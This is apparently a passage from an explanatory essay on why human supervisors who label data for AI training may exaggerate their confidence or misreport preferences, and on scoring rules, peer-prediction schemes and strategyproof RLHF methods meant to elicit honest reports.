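The decoding fails at the top because the scale ends there. To stand out from someone who believes 75%, a supervisor who believes 90% would have to say about 110%. Every supervisor who believes more than 76% therefore says "100%", and the system can only assign them the average of their beliefs, 88%. Reports between 96% and 100% never occur. Kartik proves that some supervisors in the model will bunch at the top however large the penalty for lying, although a larger penalty reduces the bunching. If the penalty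 were doubled in this example, a report of "95%" would mean a belief of 85%, and bunching would begin at 86%.

A calibration map estimated from known answers can decode reports without anyone calculating *b* or *k*, but it can't separate reports that have bunched together. Honest people also round up to 100%, so a cluster of reports there doesn't prove exaggeration. The cluster is more suspicious if it appears only where the supervisor has a stake.

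Discounting the reports also leads the supervisor to exaggerate more. If the system took every report at face value, the same supervisor would add only about 7 points to each belief. After the system learns to discount the reports, the supervisor adds up to 20 points for most beliefs above the middle of the scale. Savage warned about this escalation, but it stops in Kartik's model because each further lie carries a larger penalty than the last.

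### Building credibility in order to spend it

In these models, the system knows the supervisor's bias. In practice, it usually has to judge from past behaviour whether the supervisor is biased, and a dishonest supervisor can behave well on purpose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how people with uncertain motives become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation.

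Accurate labels are evidence that a supervisor is honest only to the extent that a dishonest supervisor would have labelled the items differently. Suppose a system assigns an 80% chance to a supervisor being honest and a 20% chance to them being an opportunist, and the supervisor then labels 20 minor items accurately. If an opportunist would have lied about one minor item in ten, the chance that this supervisor is honest rises to 97%. If an opportunist would have told the truth about all of them, it stays at 80%.

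An opportunistic supervisor can gain more by saving their lie for a valuable item. Suppose lying about an ordinary item gains them $10 but ends their influence when the truth comes out. If there is a 50% chance that they can later gain $1,000 by lying about another item, waiting is worth $500 on average. They will therefore be accurate about ordinary items and lie about the valuable one. So we can't use a supervisor's record on minor items to predict what they will do when the stakes are high, though it may show that they are knowledgeable.

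*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is unreliable, such as market gurus and company insiders. The paper shows that because honest people also make mistakes in this setting, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

For example, an honest supervisor might be right 75% of the time. An opportunist with the same knowledge who reverses one label in ten at random would be right 70% of the time. It would take about 300 checked labels for that difference to reach two standard errors, and by then the opportunist would have reversed about 30. If honest supervisors were always right, checking a single reversed label would be enough to identify the opportunist.

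Stinson and colleagues acknowledge that their unsupervised model can handle someone who is consistently wrong, but that a sophisticated bad actor could gain good standing by submitting many reliable ratings, then use it to distort the results for a few chosen claims. In a model that adds log odds, one person with a 95% record can cancel out six people who are right 62% of the time, the average in that experiment.

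A partial defence is to check the most consequential labels, not just those that are easy to check. Limiting how far any one person can move an important answer would also help, although it would waste some of what honest experts know.

Suspicion can also make honest supervisors misreport. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants what the listener wants but fears being mistaken for someone biased. Suppose an honest supervisor's private evidence is right 75% of the time, a biased supervisor always says "yes", and the system initially assigns an 80% probability to this supervisor being honest. The table shows that probability after each report, once the correct answer is available.

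| Report | True answer | Chance that the supervisor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes or no | 100% |

Biased supervisors are more likely to say "yes", so a supervisor loses credibility by saying "yes", even when that is correct, and gains it by saying "no", even when that is wrong. An honest supervisor who expects to give useful advice later therefore has a reason to say "no" now, even if the evidence points to "yes". Morris shows that if honest supervisors care enough about their later influence, first-round reports convey no information.

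If honest supervisors know that developers are looking for inflated reports, they might understate their confidence wherever they have a stake. A system that then discounted those reports would make the error worse. Separate calibration maps for items with and without a stake would handle this, because each map can raise or lower reported confidence.

Getting honest reports can also make it harder to learn who is honest. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) models a listener who is unsure about both an expert's skill and their bias. If concern for reputation leads the expert to tell the truth, the listener learns only how skilled they are, whereas some misreporting would reveal their bias too. A developer who removes supervisors' incentive to lie therefore gets better labels but doesn't find out what those supervisors would do if the incentive returned.

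### What experiments have found

Experiments support the idea that most people are reluctant to lie but will do so if they gain enough from it. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let people communicate through free messages or by giving up money, which can make a message more convincing. People preferred free messages. When the two sides' interests diverged further, free messages tended to become uninformative, and senders with high values began giving up money to be believed. Kartik's model fitted the results best of those the researchers considered.

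Chung and Harbaugh tested recommendations from experts with various incentives. Most participants were somewhat averse to lying, and decision-makers partly discounted the experts' recommendations. Disclosing the experts' incentives could improve communication but didn't guarantee unbiased advice. In *Fool Me Once* by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), leaders who could profit from recommending an investment sometimes held back to protect their credibility, as the reputation models predict.

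The alien-planet experiment by Schulz and colleagues included two dishonest sources: the "opposite" station, which in effect lied, and the station biased towards blue. In one version, 123 people were shown the right answer after each of 28 reports from a station. By the end, they had learned to reverse the lying station's advice and were almost as accurate with it as with the helpful one.

The biased station was much harder because people had to learn two rates, one for how reliable its experts were when blue was better and one for when green was better. On average they adjusted in the right direction, but only a few learned the bias properly. When three of the station's five experts chose blue, the average participant was almost undecided, although the correct probability of blue was 19%.

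Another 111 people got the opinions of a second, fairly reliable panel instead of the right answers. They did worse than chance with the lying station in the first half of the reports and no better than chance in the second. They showed no significant adjustment for the biased station. The panel's opinions contained enough information to do better, since an ideal Bayesian learner would have done nearly as well with them as with the right answers.

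Someone who exaggerates and has a stake in the outcome resembles the biased station more than the lying one, because their reports are unreliable in one direction. This suggests human reviewers will often miss this kind of exaggeration, and that a system should count errors in each direction separately.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people can detect motives. The stations had fixed rates of endorsing each policy and gained nothing from misleading anyone. A well-meaning station that had mixed up the two colours would have produced the same reports as the lying one. Participants learned what the reports meant, which doesn't require knowing why a source is wrong. Afterwards, they rated the lying station lowest for trust but higher for how much it improved their decisions.

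Stinson and colleagues tested whether rewards change how confident people say they are. They randomly assigned participants to seven conditions, three of which offered imaginary coins under different rules. Someone who was 75% sure of a claim would have earned the most coins on average by reporting 100% under one rule, 75% under another and 63% under the third. The screen showed how many coins each possible report could earn.

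The conditions had no significant effect on people's confidence, bias, accuracy or two other measures of their ratings. These measures varied more between individuals than between conditions. This suggests that people who are asked for a probability don't automatically distort it when a scoring rule rewards distortion.

This result is weak evidence about supervisors with something real to gain. The coins did not affect participants' pay, and nobody benefited from persuading anyone. Each person also took part in only one condition, with about 54 people in each, so a moderate effect could have been hidden by the large differences between individuals. A stronger test would pay the same people real money for being believed about some randomly chosen items but not others, and collect their private reports on the same claims.

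## What incentives make supervisors report what they believe?

Developers can make exaggeration unprofitable if some of the answers will eventually become known. A proper scoring rule applies the idea of a proper loss to payment, so that supervisors expect to do best by reporting what they actually believe. Log loss can serve as the penalty, and so can the Brier score, the squared difference between the report *r* and the outcome (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong). If a supervisor believes that a label has probability *p* of being right, the expected Brier penalty is

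*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*. Max, from the previous section, believes 75% and says 95%. The table shows his expected penalty for several reports, and what it would be if developers used the plain difference instead of its square.

| Report | Brier penalty | Plain difference |
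|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| 85% | 0.1975 | 0.325 |
| 95% | 0.2275 | 0.275 |
| 100% | 0.2500 | 0.250 |

The plain difference looks just as fair, but it rewards Max for claiming certainty.

Developers don't have to check every label. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule still works even if the chance that anyone will check the answer is small. A project could check one label in 20, chosen at random after the supervisor has reported, and multiply the payment for each checked label by 20.

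The rule assumes that supervisors care only about their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will move their reports towards 50% to make the payment vary less. If the payment is $1 minus the Brier penalty and a supervisor's satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the payment, a belief of 75% leads to a report of about 69%. Developers can prevent this by offering a fixed prize and making the chance of winning it 1 minus the penalty.

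The payment also has to be large relative to what the supervisor gains by exaggerating. Suppose Max believes the probability is 75%, but a manufacturer's favour is worth one cent to him for every percentage point he adds to his report. Developers pay him a fixed amount multiplied by 1 minus the Brier penalty. His best report is 100% if that amount is $1, 85% if it is $5, and 76% if it is $50. A larger payment reduces the exaggeration but never removes it entirely.

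### What payment can't fix

A scoring rule doesn't correct sincere overconfidence. Ruth, the other supervisor from the previous section, is 95% confident but right 75% of the time. She expects an average penalty of 0.0475 but gets 0.2275, the same as Max. Yet as far as she can tell, lowering her report to 75% would increase her penalty.

Ruth needs to find out how often she is right. She expects one mistake in 20 labels but will typically make five. If her error rate were 5%, she would make five or more mistakes only about 0.3% of the time, so even a short record gives her good reason to reconsider how confident she is.

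In the word-pair experiment described earlier, showing people their own calibration curves cut their calibration error by 48%. If Ruth's gap of 20 percentage points shrank by the same proportion, she would say about 85%, and her expected penalty would fall to 0.198. This drop is roughly three quarters of the possible improvement, because the penalty depends on the square of the gap. But the experiment was small, and training on one kind of question may not help with another.

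Feedback can also teach people how the payment works. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) cites a 1989 experiment in which people learned through training and feedback that honesty pays best under a proper scoring rule. That lesson would help Max but not Ruth, who is already honest.

### Paying for labels that nobody can check

When the correct answers will never be known, developers can compare supervisors with each other. The simplest scheme rewards two people when their labels match, as in a 2004 computer game that collected descriptions of images. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. She is more likely to match her partner if she types only "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages people to withhold what only they know.

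Paying raters to agree with each other can lead them to misreport their experiences, and Miller and colleagues designed the peer-prediction method to avoid this. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product gives 85% of raters a good experience, and a bad product gives 45% of raters one. A rater who has had a bad experience should still think there is a 54% chance that the next rater had a good one, so paying her for agreement would lead her to say "good".

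Under peer prediction, the rater reports only her own experience. The system uses her report to calculate the probability that the next rater will say "good", which is 71% if she says "good" and 54% if she says "bad". It then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. If her experience was bad and the rule is logarithmic, she expects a score of −0.69 for saying "bad" and −0.75 for saying "good", so she does better by being honest as long as the next rater is honest too.

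The system must know how common good products are and how often good and bad products each give a good experience, and every rater must share those beliefs. Raters' experiences must also be independent given the product's quality.

Even if all this holds, honesty is not the only stable outcome. The table shows the average score per report in the same example when all raters follow the same strategy. In each row, no rater can score higher by being the only one to change strategy.

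| What every rater does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.63 |
| Always says "good" | −0.34 |
| Always says "bad" | −0.77 |

Raters who ignore the product and always say "good" earn more than honest ones. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, and people reach it in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game. They quickly settled on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. The experiment made cheating easy, since the researchers displayed the possible earnings and gave workers many rounds to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

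Later designs make uninformative reports less profitable. One scheme for yes/no labels pays two supervisors when they give the same answer about the same item and charges them when they give the same answer about different items. If everyone always says "good", the payment and the charge cancel out. Honest raters in the example above would agree 62.5% of the time on the same product and 54.5% of the time on different products, so they would earn money on average. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this scheme to more than two answers and proves that no equilibrium pays more than honesty.

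One kind of false report remains possible, an agreed relabeling such as everyone swapping "good" and "bad". *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that a large class of schemes can't pay more for honesty than for such a relabeling when the system doesn't know in advance how common each answer should be. The agreement equations described earlier have a second solution for the same reason. When the system does know this, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows that a modified scheme for yes/no experiences can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium.

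### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed asking each rater for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than raters predicted, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. The method doesn't need the raters' shared beliefs as an input.

In the product example, raters with a good experience predict that 29% of people will say "bad", and raters with a bad experience predict 46%. A rater who had a bad experience therefore thinks the others underestimate how common "bad" will be. If the crowd is large and honest, she expects a score of +0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good", even though she expects most people to say "good".

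The original version needs many respondents and works only for categorical answers, so it can't directly score a report of "95%". It assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, and it has dishonest equilibria in which they score at least as well as they would by answering honestly.

According to Lehmann, most experiments on the truth serum don't really test it, because the researchers just told people that honesty would earn them the most. That statement does seem to make answers more honest. In one experiment, people who gave real money donated 44% of their earnings, while those asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77%. People who were first told that honest answers paid best said they would donate 47%. In another experiment, 40% voted for a real donation, 81% for a hypothetical one, and 66% for a hypothetical one after hearing the statement.

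But the statement is true only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions hold. Supervisors who do the job every week may discover this and stop believing the developers. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use.

A simpler method is to score supervisors against a panel that probably knows more than they do. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and paid some of them for predicting what a group of proven forecasters had said. Lehmann reports that the people paid this way were significantly more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes. The method depends on supervisors believing that the panel is good. It also penalises anyone who correctly disagrees with the panel, so it can't correct the panel's mistakes.

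### Supervisors who care what the system learns

All these methods assume that supervisors care only about their pay, but some supervisors also want to influence the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the third person says 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 they want.

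The median is 6 whether the third person says 3 or 0. Someone who wants a rating below the median can't lower it by reporting a lower number. They can only raise it, which moves it further from what they want. Reporting honestly is therefore always a best strategy for people who only want the final rating to be as close as possible to their own.

Supervisors can manipulate comparisons between responses in the same way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that standard RLHF implicitly averages people's choices much like a Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats on each ballot. A supervisor who likes response A best and sees B as its main rival can help A by claiming that B is worse than everything else.

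Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how misreporting affects the final model. In their example (the names are invented), Ana cares only about accuracy and Ben only about friendliness, and the system chooses the model with the highest total value to both. Ana can answer every comparison as if she disliked friendliness as much as she likes accuracy.

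| | Accuracy | Friendliness | Total if Ana is honest | Total if Ana misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Ana gets model B by misreporting, which raises her value from 0.50 to 0.75 and leaves Ben with nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to protect the worst-off person can fail in the same way. They also prove that a single supervisor can make the result almost worthless for everyone by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values and that only the supervisor's preferred model has.

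Payments could solve Ana's case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions proposals based on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, which charge people for the harm their reports cause to others. Ana's misreport leaves Ben 0.50 worse off, so after the charge she would be left with 0.25, half of what she would get by reporting honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. The payments would also require measuring everyone's preferences in money.

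### A median for reward models

A learning method is strategyproof if no supervisor can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that comes close without using payments:

1. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each supervisor's choices. Each one gives a weight to every feature, such as accuracy, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the median weight across supervisors, allowing for every value within the margins.
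3. Choose the language model that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

The most anyone can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per supervisor. Quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the models that could result from different reports.

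The guarantee assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. Under the second assumption, the system needs only the sign of the median weight on each feature. A supervisor who likes accuracy and exaggerates how much doesn't change that sign, so this kind of exaggeration does no harm. Real language models probably violate the second assumption, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer. The work is entirely theoretical and includes no test on a language model.

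Without such an assumption, ensuring honest reports can greatly reduce the total value of the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* supervisors, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total value. Suppose ten supervisors each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, and all ten value the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth only 1. But when there are many options, a strategyproof method must essentially either follow one fixed person or choose between two options fixed in advance, so it will usually miss the shared second choice.

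The median method avoids this worst case, but it ignores how strongly supervisors feel. Suppose nine supervisors put a weight of +1 on a feature and one puts −10 on it. The median is +1, but the average is −0.1, which would mean the feature does more harm than good overall if all the reports were sincere. In that case the average has the right sign and the median doesn't. But if the tenth supervisor exaggerated and really meant −1, the true average is +0.8, so the median has the right sign and the average of the reports doesn't.

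Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that their method approaches the best total value as the numbers of supervisors and comparisons grow. This claim seems too strong, because their proof relies on the median approaching the average. That happens if preferences are spread symmetrically, but in the example the median would stay at +1 and the average at −0.1 even if more supervisors joined in the same proportions.

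Asking supervisors only for choices, not confidence reports, also limits what an exaggerator can do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if supervisors can misreport only which option they prefer, not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule that decides each issue separately. The upper bound on the gap between RLHF and that rule shrinks as supervisors become more decisive. The bound is about five times smaller if they pick their true preference on their least clear-cut question 99% of the time rather than 95%.

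### Paying annotators to take care

Carelessness is probably more common than manipulation. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges a fraction *η* of comparisons carefully and answers the rest at random. The company employing the annotator wants to estimate *η* and base pay on it.

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same items. Liu and colleagues calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal version of this check needs 100 to 500 items per annotator, because most of the comparisons are close. If careful people choose A 60% of the time, an expert and a careful annotator will agree on only 52% of items, and an annotator who guesses at random will agree with the expert on 50%.

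One proposal is to show annotators some items twice and count how often their two answers match. If an annotator who is always careful matches on 95% of repeated items, one who is careful 80% of the time will match on 86%. That difference is much easier to detect.

The 95% may be optimistic, since people in the study described earlier were much less consistent when they repeated comparisons after three days. Annotators can also be consistent without being careful, such as by always choosing the longer response. A supervisor who exaggerates the same way every time would also pass a consistency check.

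Liu and colleagues then compared two kinds of contract. One pays a bonus to annotators who pass a threshold, and the other pays in proportion to measured quality. For each, they measured how much worse off the company is than if it could observe the annotator's care directly. With *n* checked items, this shortfall is proportional to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the bonus and 1/*n* for proportional pay, and no other contract reduces it faster than 1/*n*. Going from 100 to 400 checked items therefore cuts the shortfall by 56% with a bonus and by 75% with proportional pay.

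The model concerns effort, not honesty, but proportional pay also works better for confidence reports. Suppose developers offer a bonus for each label with a Brier penalty below 0.05. A supervisor who honestly reports 75% can never earn it, because the penalty is 0.0625 even when the label is right. Reporting 78% instead would earn the bonus three times in four. Pay that falls in proportion to the Brier penalty has no threshold, so it doesn't give supervisors this reason to exaggerate.

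### When supervisors expect a discount

A system that recalibrates reports can undo these incentives, because supervisors who expect the system to discount their reports may exaggerate more. Whether they do depends on what they want and on whether the original or the recalibrated report determines their pay.

| What the supervisor wants | Exaggeration if the system believes reports | Exaggeration after the system learns to correct them |
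|---|---|---|
| The highest payment, based on the original report | None | None |
| The highest possible estimate from the system | 10 points | 10 points |
| An estimate 10 points above their own belief | 7 points | Up to 20 points |

The second row shows Max with the $5 payment. Once the system subtracts 10 points from all his reports, adding another point still raises the estimate by one point and costs him as much as before, so he has no reason to exaggerate more. The third row shows Kartik's example from the previous section, where the supervisor aims for a particular estimate. A Brier payment creates the kind of penalty Kartik assumed, because the expected cost of a false report is proportional to (*r* − *p*)². Doubling the payment would halve the 20 points.

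Basing the payment on the corrected number would be a mistake, because it would give even a sincere supervisor a reason to exaggerate. Ruth believes 95%, and the system corrects her "95%" to 75%. If her pay depended on the corrected number, she would want it to be 95%, and under the log-odds map she would have to report 99.96%. The system would then learn a steeper discount, and she would have to report something even more extreme. Developers can avoid this by scoring the original report and using the corrected one only for training.

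Discounting can also give supervisors a reason to exaggerate when the system takes the median of their estimates. Suppose a supervisor who used to exaggerate now honestly reports 80%, but the system still applies its old correction and lowers this to 63%. The other two supervisors' estimates are 60% and 78%, so the median is 63%. If the supervisor reports 95% instead, the system lowers it to 75%, and the median rises to 75%, much closer to the 80% they believe. The median rewards honesty only if the system uses each report as given or corrects it accurately.

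Developers could keep the discount secret. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate a vote when they don't know the rule or how others will vote, but that developers often can't guarantee this ignorance.

Another option is to reward honest supervisors with more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls a method truthful if honest workers gain more long-term influence or payment than they would by misreporting. If the correct answers are known, a system could do this by multiplying a supervisor's weight by 1 minus the Brier penalty after each checked label. If Max's labels are independent, his expected weight after ten of them is about 1.7 times as high if he reports his true confidence of 75% as it is if he says 95%.

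This works only while supervisors value their future influence. It fails on a supervisor's last item, and it fails with the opportunist described earlier, who saves a lie for one valuable item. In those cases, developers need a payment that depends on the answer to that particular item and is large compared with what the supervisor could gain by lying.
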